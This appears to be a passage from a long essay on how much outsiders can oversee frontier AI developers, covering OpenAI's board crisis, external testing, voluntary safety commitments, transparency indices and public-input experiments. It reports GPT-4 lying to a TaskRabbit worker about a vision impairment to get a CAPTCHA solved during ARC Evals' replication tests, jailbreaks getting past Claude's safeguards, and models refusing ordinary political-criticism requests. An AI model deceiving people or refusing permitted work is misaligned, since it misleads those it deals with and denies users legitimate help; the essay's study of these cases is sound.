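Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine a few days later. Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024) summarises their reply. They said that WilmerHale had rejected the idea that safety concerns led to the dismissal, that the board had formed a new safety committee, and that OpenAI had made voluntary commitments to the White House. In six months of working with Altman, they had found him "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues". They said OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. They also said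 that OpenAI favoured effective regulation of AGI and that Altman had implored lawmakers to provide it.

The point about ChatGPT is reasonable, since nobody at OpenAI needed to foresee how popular it would become, and a chief executive does not take every research release to the board. It explains why Altman might not have mentioned ChatGPT, but it does not address the other examples. Their testimony to his candour deserves some weight because it is first-hand, but six months is a short time, and a chief executive who has just survived a dismissal has a strong reason to be forthcoming. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI companies, accused them in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection* of attacking a straw man.

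The two pairs of directors disagreed about how far the public could rely on OpenAI's own arrangements without government regulation, not about whether governments should regulate. Taylor and Summers offered their own good opinion of Altman, along with a committee and a set of voluntary commitments that OpenAI could change whenever it liked. Toner and McCauley had held a much stronger power, the right to dismiss the chief executive, and it had not been enough.

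### Why legal control was not enough

The old board would have done fairly well on several of the six tests. Its independent directors held no equity, and no investor could remove them. They could impose the most serious consequence available to any overseer of a company. The board's weakness on paper was that the directors relied on the executive they were supervising for most of their information. They also seem to have had little staff support of their own. Nadella testified that he knew of no full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026, though he was an outsider.

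The board controlled OpenAI's legal entity, but it lost because the researchers who made the company valuable could resign together, and Microsoft had the money and computers to employ them. The directors could have refused to give in and overseen what was left. They chose to keep the company in one piece, which was probably the responsible choice, but it showed that a similar threat might work again. Customers applied no opposing pressure. Altman said OpenAI had not lost a single one, although its board had just said publicly that he was not candid.

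A more skilful board might have won. The directors gave no examples to justify firing Altman, did not warn Microsoft and were unprepared for the reaction. Murati and Sutskever both had serious doubts about Altman, and might have persuaded colleagues to support the board if it had presented evidence on the first day. One badly handled dismissal can't prove that every such board will fail, but directors who need the staff's consent to act have much less independence than OpenAI's legal documents gave them.

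An outside evaluator that is free to publish cannot dismiss anyone, but it does not need employees to agree with its findings. A regulator could have applied its order to Microsoft as well, so the staff could not have escaped it by moving there. Unlike the American nuclear operators' institute, OpenAI's directors had no such regulator backing them. Outsiders would, however, have at least as much trouble getting information. Toner and McCauley believed the chief executive was keeping things from them even though they sat on the board, and an evaluator with a few weeks' access and no right to question him would find that even harder to detect.

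## The first outside testers and the voluntary promises, 2019 to 2025

In 2019 OpenAI gave outside researchers early access to GPT-2, a program that could continue almost any passage of text. When it announced the model that February, OpenAI warned that people might use it to write fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. It published a small version with 124 million parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and held back the full version, which had 1.5 billion. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November. OpenAI called this a staged release and intended each step to give people time to look for misuse before the next one.

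In the meantime OpenAI shared the larger versions with researchers at four institutions. A team at Cornell asked readers how credible they found the model's news stories. Terrorism specialists at the Middlebury Institute trained it further on extremist writing and found that it could produce propaganda. OpenAI reported these results and released the full model anyway, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then a longer delay would have achieved little, because two recent Brown University graduates had built and released their own copy.

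OpenAI chose these researchers, and they had no say over the release. But they could study the model properly and report unwelcome results, which was more than some later testers could do. OpenAI also had little to lose, since GPT-2 was not a product and no customers were waiting for it.

In April 2020 Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, and dozens of co-authors from universities, companies and non-profits published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. They wanted developers to make verifiable claims, which other people can test against evidence, and proposed ten ways to support them. The technical proposals included precise measurement of the computing power a project had used, which would let an outsider check what a developer said about the project's size. The institutional proposals included third-party audits, red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave), bounties for outsiders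 who find safety flaws, and the sharing of information about accidents.

Brundage and his co-authors described several possible kinds of audit, ranging from audits by an independent body with government power to punish, to a company auditing itself and publishing part of the result. They didn't choose one, but recommended a task force to work out how to conduct and fund audits. That was reasonable in 2020, when there was no agreed standard to audit against. But a company could start red-teaming and bounties at once, on its own terms, and the industry took up those ideas first.

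### Who tested GPT-4, and what they could do

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In between, it asked more than 50 outside experts, in fields such as cybersecurity, biological risk and international security, to look for faults. It described their work in the model's system card, a document that a developer publishes alongside a model to report its tests and known risks. OpenAI also stated there that taking part did not mean endorsing its release plans.

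One of the testers was ARC Evals, a team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center that later became METR. It examined whether GPT-4 could get money and computing power, copy itself to a new server and carry on without human help. In the best-known exercise, the model needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. It messaged a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit, who asked whether it was a robot. The model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. A researcher was helping the model to act, so it was not operating independently. ARC Evals concluded from preliminary experiments that the versions it had tested could not replicate on their own.

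ARC Evals did not test the version released to the public, which could handle longer texts and was better at some kinds of problem than the versions it tested. It also could not fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on a particular task, which can bring out abilities that ordinary prompting misses. OpenAI disclosed both limits in the system card and wrote that a reliable judgment of the risk would require ARC to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning. OpenAI released GPT-4 before ARC had done either.

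METR later said that nobody should consider it to have audited GPT-4, or Anthropic's Claude, on which it had done similar work. It published this clarification because people had started to describe it as an auditor, when it had only been trying out what an audit might involve. Its access had been too limited for a proper evaluation, and there was no formal expectation that its results would affect the decision to release. It had worked under a confidentiality agreement, with neither a right nor a duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. METR's denial is easy to believe because it had little to gain by playing down its own importance.

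The arrangement fails most of the six tests. OpenAI picked the tester, limited what it could see, controlled what it could publish and did not have to act on the results. No standing agreement required OpenAI to invite ARC Evals again. Payment is less of a concern, since METR has described receiving computing credits from developers, which create less dependence than a fee. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the embarrassing TaskRabbit story, which it could have kept to itself.

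### What the companies promised

Four months after GPT-4's release, seven companies made a set of voluntary commitments at the White House. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, set out the eight promises:

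1. Test models through internal and external red-teaming, covering biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks among others.
2. Share information about risks with other companies and governments.
3. Protect unreleased model weights, the files that contain a trained model.
4. Encourage outsiders to find and report weaknesses, for example through bounties.
5. Help people recognise AI-generated sound and images.
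6. Report publicly on what models can do, where they fall short and how the company tested them.
7. Research risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Use AI to address major social problems, and support public education about it.

The companies made a real promise of outside testing in the form of external red-teaming, but they did not say who the testers would be, how long they would have or whether they could publish. They did not promise third-party audits, which Brundage and his co-authors had listed first among their institutional proposals. The first seven companies also limited their promises to future models more powerful than anything already released, and the later signatories limited theirs to future models more powerful than their own current best. The companies said they intended to keep the promises until regulation on the same subjects came into force,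 but they faced no penalty for breaking them.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. This went further than the White House promises, which did not commit companies to withhold a model after a bad result. But each company would set its own thresholds and decide whether it had crossed them.

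The companies made weaker promises about outsiders. They would consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". They would also explain how, "if at all", outsiders took part in assessing risks and checking whether the company had followed its framework, so a company could keep that promise by saying that no outsiders took part.

Most of the large American developers published frameworks on time. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article by Gallagher that draws on a watchdog group's records, reports that xAI met the deadline with a draft made up largely of placeholders and produced a fuller version six months late. The fuller version barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. It said the limit did not apply because the model was for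 writing code. Gallagher replies that loss of control may be a greater danger in models that act on a user's behalf. A company could exempt its own model from its framework, as xAI did, or rewrite the framework, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its promise to pause.

### The UK institute's early access

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, around the time of its summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. There, governments and leading developers backed a plan for governments to test new models before and after release. Their statement set no dates, required no particular kind of access and had no legal force.

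In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading developers had still not given the institute access before release. Google DeepMind had gone furthest toward doing so. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before release was a nice idea but very hard to do. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that companies could not jump through hoops in every country and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. Companies had also complained to the Financial Times that they did not know how long the British tests would take or how the institute would give feedback.

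Some of these objections were fair. The institute was only a few months old, and a company that hands over an unreleased model takes a security risk. Clegg's argument would have been stronger if testing in America had been well under way, but the US institute was even newer. The Bletchley statement was so loose that it is difficult to show anyone broke it. The episode does show that a company gives up little by agreeing to outside testing in principle.

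Access then improved quickly. Anthropic let the UK institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024, and in August both Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the US institute. OpenAI reported in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, prepared for the Paris summit, that the two institutes had tested its o1-preview and o1 models. The institutes published joint reports on o1 and on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the Claude report, published after Anthropic had released the model, they said that publicly known tricks had got round its safeguards in most cases.

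Testing by the two institutes was a considerable improvement on the testing of GPT-4. Taxpayers funded the institutes, which had their own technical staff and could publish unflattering results under their own names. Earlier, in May 2024, the UK institute had reported weak safeguards in five models but identified them only by colours. No company had to give the institutes access, and neither institute could delay a release.

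### Days instead of months

Testers also had less time to work. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed the safety tests of GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, into one week, and that staff had received invitations to a launch party before the tests were finished. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that staff and outside groups now had only days to test OpenAI's newest models, whereas GPT-4's testers had had about six months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had become more efficient, partly by automating tests, and that it struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

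Automation saves time when testers already know what to look for, such as when they run a thousand questions about dangerous biology overnight. It helps less with faults that nobody has thought of, which was the kind the GPT-4 tester described. A compressed schedule probably also harms outside testing more than OpenAI's own, because its staff can study a model throughout development, while outsiders usually can't start until the company gives them access.

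According to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, a set of disclosures that university researchers scored, OpenAI said that outside assessors of o3 and o4-mini had received both early versions and the final candidates for launch. The assessors of the two models, which were released in April 2025, included METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Pattern Labs. This improvement in access met one of the main objections to the testing of GPT-4, but METR still said that it had had relatively little time.

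### What employees could say

Employees know things that no visiting evaluator will find in a few days. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticize it or mention that the promise existed. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the promise, could lose equity they had already earned, which for many was most of their wealth. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign, expecting to give up equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth.

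Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned equity and never would. He said he had not known about the provision, should have known, and was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents that contained the provision and carried his signature. Chief executives sign many papers they haven't read closely, so the signature does not prove he lied. OpenAI apologized, removed the provision and released most former employees from their promises. Anthropic admitted in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had contained similar promises, and said it would not enforce them.

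The threat did not have to be carried out to work, because someone who has signed such an agreement will think hard before speaking to a journalist, a regulator or METR. If that person says nothing, outsiders can't tell whether they are content or afraid to speak. Grossman's apple buyers can draw conclusions from a seller's silence because they know the seller is free to speak, so his reasoning doesn't apply here.

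In June 2024, 11 current and former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of them stayed anonymous. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but that many of the risks that worried them came from conduct that was not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop forbidding criticism about risk and to encourage open discussion of it. They also wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and protection for people who went public after other routes had failed.

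OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was important, and already had an anonymous hotline. In October 2024 it published a policy on raising concerns, which bans retaliation and confirms that staff may go to government agencies. OpenAI's own legal and employee relations teams investigate most reports, and some go to a board committee. The policy meets some of the signatories' requests but does not include the independent expert body, which would have been the most useful part for someone worried about a danger that breaks no law.

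### Scoring the White House promises

Wang and colleagues made the most detailed check on the White House promises. They drew 30 yes-or-no indicators from the wording of the eight commitments and applied them to all 16 companies, looking only at what each company had published about itself by the end of 2024. Two authors scored every item separately and agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest.

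The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Amazon and Meta scored 67%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The top six are also the members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association for frontier safety. Membership might have encouraged good practice, but these companies also have the most staff to carry out such promises and write about them.

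On matters close to outside oversight, the scores were lower:

| Promise or part of a promise | Result across the 16 companies |
|---|---|
| Encourage outsiders to report weaknesses | Average of 34%; eight companies scored zero |
| Share non-public information with governments | Two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Red-team all the risk areas named in the commitment | Two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic |
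| Protect model weights | Average of 17%; eleven companies scored zero |
| Publish what models can do | All 16 companies |

Wang and colleagues also give a score of 22.9% for protecting model weights, but the individual scores they describe are consistent only with 17%. They point out that companies have a commercial reason to publish what their models can do. The pattern is consistent with companies disclosing what interests customers. They found the low score for outside reporting surprising, since a bounty attracts no reports if nobody has heard of it.

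The highest average, 92%, was for the promise about AI-generated sound and images, but it overstates how well companies kept that promise. Half of them made no models of that kind and automatically received all four points. Palantir, a data-analysis company, scored 37% overall but would have scored 27% without those points.

### The Transparency Index

The White House study covers a single date, but the Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities, allows some comparison over time. It gives companies up to 100 points for what they disclose about their data, their models and how people use them. The best scores in the first edition ranged only from 47 to 54, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. For the second edition, the researchers asked 19 companies to fill in reports themselves,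 and 14 did, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024). The latest edition is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025).

| Edition | Companies scored | Who compiled the information | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The researchers | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies; the researchers for the other six | 41 | 95 |

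Much of the rise in 2024 came from the new method. On average, each company used its report to disclose previously unpublished information on 16.6 indicators. It is encouraging that companies did this at a university's request.

The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, left nine unchanged and made several of the others stricter. A company that disclosed as much as before could have lost points. Wan and colleagues describe the result as a decline in transparency, but the averages alone can't establish one.

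Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that participation fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, when seven of the 23 companies asked to submit a report agreed. The list of companies had changed, but among the nine that appeared in both years, Anthropic and Mistral stopped submitting reports. One company that declined said its team was too busy, and another said it didn't regard itself as an AI developer. Some companies also stopped disclosing specific facts. AI21 Labs, which came third, had disclosed in 2024 how much computing power and energy it used for training, but didn't in 2025.

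The rankings are also informative, because every company faced the same new questions. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second in 2023 to last and second to last in 2025. Anthropic did not submit a report in 2025 but received credit for almost everything OpenAI was credited for, and more, so whether a company submits a report is evidently a poor guide to its openness.

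All five Frontier Model Forum members in the index finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid a bad ranking but gain little from a very good one. This result falls far short of the full disclosure that Grossman's model predicts. xAI scored 14, and the gap between it and the leaders did not push the others to compete on openness. The model fits better among companies that sell mainly to businesses. IBM scored 95, and the top three all sold mainly to businesses. Business buyers can ask detailed questions before they sign a contract, so disclosure is more likely to bring in a sale.

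### What public documents leave out

Both studies measure what companies have written down. A zero from Wang and colleagues could mean that a company broke its promise or that it kept the promise without saying so. Only the sixth commitment required public reports, and a company has good reason not to describe exactly how it guards its model weights. The researchers may also have missed relevant information. Wan and colleagues had an AI agent repeat their search of public material for the six companies that sent no report in 2025, and it found information they had overlooked for an average of 13 indicators per company.

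Documents can also make a company look better than it is. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against them. Meta, for example, received the point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection organizations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. No public document can show how a company would have behaved if it had promised nothing, and some of the red-teaming for which companies got credit had started before they made their promises at the White House.

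The Transparency Index has another limit as a measure of oversight, because companies earn points for describing their arrangements, however weak they are. OpenAI earned the point on whether a body reviews models before release by naming its Safety Advisory Group, which is internal. It could also have earned the point by stating that it had no such body. This scoring is sensible for an index of transparency, but a high score does not mean that anyone outside the company has power over it.

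One indicator, for outside evaluation before release, comes close to the six tests. To score the point, a company must name the evaluators, disclose the terms, including who controls publication, and say whether anyone was paid. OpenAI named its evaluators for o3 but didn't disclose the terms or payments, so Stanford CRFM scored it zero. Readers could learn that METR and Apollo Research had tested the model, but not whether OpenAI could have stopped them from publishing, which the company could have explained in a paragraph without revealing a trade secret.

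### Why there were so few real audits

An Anthropic employee and a member of METR's staff disagreed about outside audits in an online discussion. The Anthropic employee said he knew of no third party that could perform a strong audit of a developer, and cited METR's own statement that it was not an auditor. Anthropic had promised to seek outside experts' comments on its reports about its models' abilities and safeguards, and it was funding new evaluators. On this view, the audits being demanded were not yet available, so the lack of one did not show low ambition at Anthropic.

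Another participant objected that METR had blamed confidentiality and poor access as well as its own limits. Anthropic could give METR better access before release and let it publish.

METR conceded part of Anthropic's case in its reply. It said it had too few people to promise every leading developer a thorough evaluation at short notice, and it understood that this was annoying for them. It also did not want to discourage other evaluators from entering the field, or to let the public think it was overseeing companies when it wasn't. But it said that companies' reluctance to share access and information was a bigger obstacle than its own capacity or expertise. It thought it would be misleading to suggest that Anthropic was eager for outside oversight but couldn't find anyone useful.

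Each side had an interest in its answer, since a developer looks better if the shortage lies elsewhere and an evaluator benefits from wider access. METR's argument is more persuasive because it gave examples of oversight that don't require a large staff. An evaluator could comment on a company's safety framework or testing plans, go through a checklist of good practice, or place one employee inside the company to observe. METR also offered to accept blame publicly if it had a formal agreement but then lacked the staff for an evaluation.

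Anthropic's point was stronger for a full audit. In 2024 there was no accepted standard for auditing a frontier developer, and few outsiders had run tests at that scale. The two shortages also reinforce each other. People will not train for years to become auditors if no company will let them in, and companies can then truthfully say that no qualified auditors exist. Developers could do more about this than evaluators because they already had the models, the money and most of the experts.

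## What users and the public were allowed to decide, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have also asked people with no special knowledge of AI how their models should behave. Members of the public have a claim to be heard because they will live with the product, whereas the argument for inviting METR or a government institute is that an evaluator may find faults the company missed. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), which announced a grant programme that May, said that decisions about deploying the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight".

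### Leaving, complaining and deciding

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways customers can put pressure on a company. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. When customers leave, the company loses money but learns little about what went wrong. Complaints give it more information, but it can ignore them if the people complaining are unlikely to leave.

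Hirschman also saw how exit could fail. The customers who care most about quality often leave first, so the company loses its best critics. If every company in an industry has the same fault, customers may switch from one to another, and each company gains about as many unhappy customers as it loses. Moving from ChatGPT to Gemini, for example, does not help someone who thinks that all the leading AI developers release models too quickly.

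People can also be heard without having power over the decision. Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on involving residents in the rebuilding of poor neighbourhoods, described eight levels of participation in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). On the lowest two, officials only try to persuade or "cure" the participants. On the next three, which she called informing, consultation and placation, people may learn about a plan and comment on it, but officials keep the right to decide. Only on the top three, from partnership to citizen control, can participants make officials do something they would rather not do.

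Arnstein was writing about people whose homes were at stake. A person who spends an hour ranking chatbot answers has a weaker claim to control, so a low rung on her ladder can be acceptable if the company doesn't describe consultation as shared power.

### Ten grants for democratic experiments

OpenAI's nonprofit offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in democratic ways of deciding what rules AI systems should follow. Each team had to involve at least 500 people and publish its results by October 2023. OpenAI defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group exchanges opinions, deliberates and decides on an outcome. But it said the experiments were not meant to bind anyone, "at least for now", and would complement rather than replace government regulation.

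OpenAI also limited the grants to questions about how models behave, such as whether an assistant should give medical advice or how it should describe public figures. OpenAI's reason was that it could change a model's behaviour as a team recommended and compare the two versions. It acknowledged that a democratic process could address other matters, including how to distribute AI's economic benefits, but it did not invite the teams to consider whether it should release a model at all.

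Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied for OpenAI's grants for democratic inputs to AI, and a committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts chose ten. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) summarises what the teams learned. One team, Collective Dialogues, drafted policies with American participants on subjects that included vaccine information. Every policy had more than 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike. The team also found a small group in every session who thought it wrong to stop an assistant from answering certain questions, whatever the reason, and a majority vote overruled them.

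Other results made a stable public mandate look harder to obtain. Many teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. Some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI than others, and that optimists were also more enthusiastic about how models behaved. A team from Rappler, a Philippine news organisation, had trouble transcribing discussions because speech-recognition software worked poorly in several Filipino languages.

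The grants produced prototypes and published code. OpenAI said it would form a "Collective Alignment" team to build a system for collecting public views and using them to shape its models, but it did not identify any product change that had come from the ten projects. VentureBeat ran the headline *Is OpenAI's moonshot to integrate democracy into AI tech more than PR?* It was too early to tell, since a million dollars' worth of prototypes would be a reasonable first step if OpenAI later used them.

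### A constitution written by a thousand Americans

In 2023, Anthropic trained a model on rules that the public had written. It worked with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit that develops ways for the public to shape technology. CIP argued that public input was crucial because AI would affect how people work and communicate on a huge scale.

The experiment built on Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with a written list of principles called a constitution. In one stage of training, a model produces two answers to a prompt, and an AI system picks the one that better fits a principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". Those choices are then used as training feedback, so changing the list changes what the model learns to prefer.

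Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, described how they replaced Anthropic's list with a public one:

1. They recruited 1,002 American adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region, and screened out people who had never heard of generative AI.
2. Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own after casting 30 votes. To start them off, the researchers supplied 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution.
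3. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and proposals that a constitution could not carry out, leaving 275.
4. Software sorted the voters into two groups with different patterns of opinion, one nearly twice as large as the other.
5. The researchers kept the statements with the most support across both groups, merged similar ones and reworded them as instructions to the model.

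For the fifth step they multiplied the share of each group that agreed with a statement:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

If 90% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one agree with a statement, about 72% of all voters support it, but its score is only 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The lowest-scoring statement in the constitution scored 0.723. Since neither share can be more than 1, a statement failed if fewer than about 72% of either group agreed with it. If support was equal in both groups, it needed about 85% in each.

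Approval took more than a simple majority, because each of the two groups could block a statement, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls this a kind of majority rule. People whose views fitted neither group had no such protection. The researchers set the cut-off for a technical reason, to give the public constitution 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's, so that the training would be more likely to work.

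Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023) reported that the public version of the rules had 75 principles and Anthropic's had 58. About half the ideas overlapped. The public put more weight on objectivity and on serving people with disabilities, and tended to say what a model should do rather than what it should avoid.

Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions.

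| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Broad test of knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as rated by people | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Social bias, in nine categories | Lower in all nine | Higher in all nine |

The difference between the two models' harm scores from raters was only just statistically significant. The paper's text and table label the score in opposite ways, so it is unclear which model did better. On political opinions, neither model leaned further left or right than the other, but the public model resembled every group slightly less, probably because it declined to give opinions more often. It was more likely to answer factual questions. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that the landing was real,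 while the other model refused.

This is good evidence that a company can train a model on public rules without making it less capable. The evidence that the model follows those rules is weaker. Huang and colleagues did not measure this directly, and they wrote some of their prompts specifically to bring out differences between the constitutions. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, and most of the hard decisions involve such conflicts.

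The effect on the product was small. Anthropic had invited participants to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (*Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023), but it trained only a small research version of Claude on all their rules. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights. In January 2026 it replaced its list of principles with a much longer constitution, which its own staff wrote with comments from outside experts.

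### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI sets out how it wants its models to behave in a public document, the Model Spec. It used pilot studies with about 1,000 people to inform some changes to the document, according to *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). It later reported a larger exercise in *Collective alignment* (August 2025).

About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States. Each saw five to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the rankings. OpenAI then had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, which the participants did not read. Participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Most disagreement was about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

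The 80% agreement is weaker support for OpenAI's rules than it looks. OpenAI chose the prompts, and the model that interpreted the rules had already been trained on human preferences, which may partly explain why it agreed with people. OpenAI disclosed both problems. Participants also had no opportunity to read a rule and reject it.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a model looked for patterns, drafted amendments and tested whether they would bring the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted amendments, and a model checked them against participants' written reasons. The researcher noticed that people wanted the assistant to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. OpenAI's staff then decided which proposals to adopt and did not take the final wording back to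 the participants.

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the results, reproduces one adopted change and two proposals that OpenAI did not adopt:

| Subject | What OpenAI did | Reason or effect |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a general audience | Adopted a clarification | The permission applies whatever the topic, politician or party |
| Political content tailored to particular people or groups | Declined, though many participants favoured it | Risk of individual political targeting on a large scale |
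| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred, though a large share supported it | Needed more research and safeguards |

Participants wanted looser rules than OpenAI did on both proposals that the company held back. OpenAI's caution about political messages was probably right. Adapting one leaflet to a neighbour's interests is harmless, but a campaign could make the same request a million times. Participants judged each case separately and had no reason to consider that scale. OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions* still bars personalised campaign messages for distribution, even when a person checks each one before sending it.

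By contrast, Altman announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults that December, though OpenAI then postponed it. The survey may have encouraged him, but the feature already had an obvious commercial case because it was popular and subscribers would pay for it.

OpenAI also said it was less likely to adopt public proposals to change rules higher in its hierarchy. No user or developer can override the highest rules, which include those meant to prevent catastrophic harm. There are good reasons not to base such rules on a survey of 1,000 people, but this approach gave the public the most influence over behaviour that users could often already change by asking the model.

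### More data in 2026, and the same people deciding

In January 2026, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) published criteria that the 2025 participants had rated or written for individual prompts. On a question about universal basic income, for example, people wanted arguments on both sides and evidence from real trials. The cleaned data covered 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria. Other researchers can therefore study what participants wanted without relying on OpenAI's summary.

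The researchers turned the criteria into a score for a model's answers and tested it on 982 people, 297 of whom had not taken part before. The score predicted the group's overall preferences better than those of individuals. It put about 75% of pairs of answers in the same order as the group's combined ranking. When two answers had different scores, individuals preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

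The scoring formula also affected whose views counted. In the fuller version of the data, a criterion's weight was its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. When a participant wrote a criterion, only that participant rated it, so its multiplier was 1. A criterion that the researchers supplied and 16 people rated had a multiplier of 2. Giving more weight to a larger sample makes statistical sense, but it meant that the researchers' criteria counted about twice as much as participants' criteria with the same average rating.

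Hitzig and colleagues offered the score as a diagnostic tool and warned that a higher one is not always better. OpenAI was not required to act on the score. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), anyone at the company can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group of staff from across the company approves the final version. OpenAI said it had made many changes because of public feedback and was investing in further public input, but it gave outsiders no vote.

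The same document separates the Model Spec, which OpenAI's surveys covered, from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's safety framework. Survey participants had no say over what level of biological or hacking ability should stop a release, or whether OpenAI should begin training a larger model. The public constitution affected training most directly, since it changed what one model learned, but Anthropic had already decided to build the model and did not ask participants about its safety thresholds.

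### A board with power over single posts

Meta has gone further in its social media business. Its Oversight Board, which began taking cases in 2020, hears disputes over what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. The Board's decisions on individual content are binding, according to its *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). Meta has to respond to the Board's policy recommendations but does not have to follow them. In 2021 the Board upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump but ruled that it could not be indefinite, and Facebook then set a term of two years.

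The Board's 20 current members are experts, not a sample of users, so this is not public participation in Arnstein's sense. It does show that a technology company can hand over some decisions, though the ones Meta handed over affect one post or account at a time. Meta decided on its own to end its American fact-checking programme and relax its rules on hateful speech in January 2025. The Board later criticised it for announcing the changes hastily and outside its regular procedure. The Board also cannot order Meta to redesign the system that chooses which posts people see, which probably affects far more speech than all of the Board's rulings together.

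Meta funds the Oversight Board through a trust that gives the Board some protection from day-to-day pressure. The Board decides what it says publicly, and in July 2026 it published its first test of AI models. It asked ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI to write flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. The models refused 14% of requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34% of requests about countries that restrict it. The Board sent all its requests from an Australian address, so the law where the user was does not explain the difference.

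The Oversight Board needed no company's permission for the test because it used commercial services that any customer can buy. It could therefore publish an unflattering result about five developers, including Meta, which funds it. But the Board acknowledged that it could not tell whether the pattern came from the training data, later training or a deliberate restriction. Finding out would require inside access, which only the companies can give. The Board's recommendation that AI companies disclose how they respond to government requests is not binding, even on Meta.

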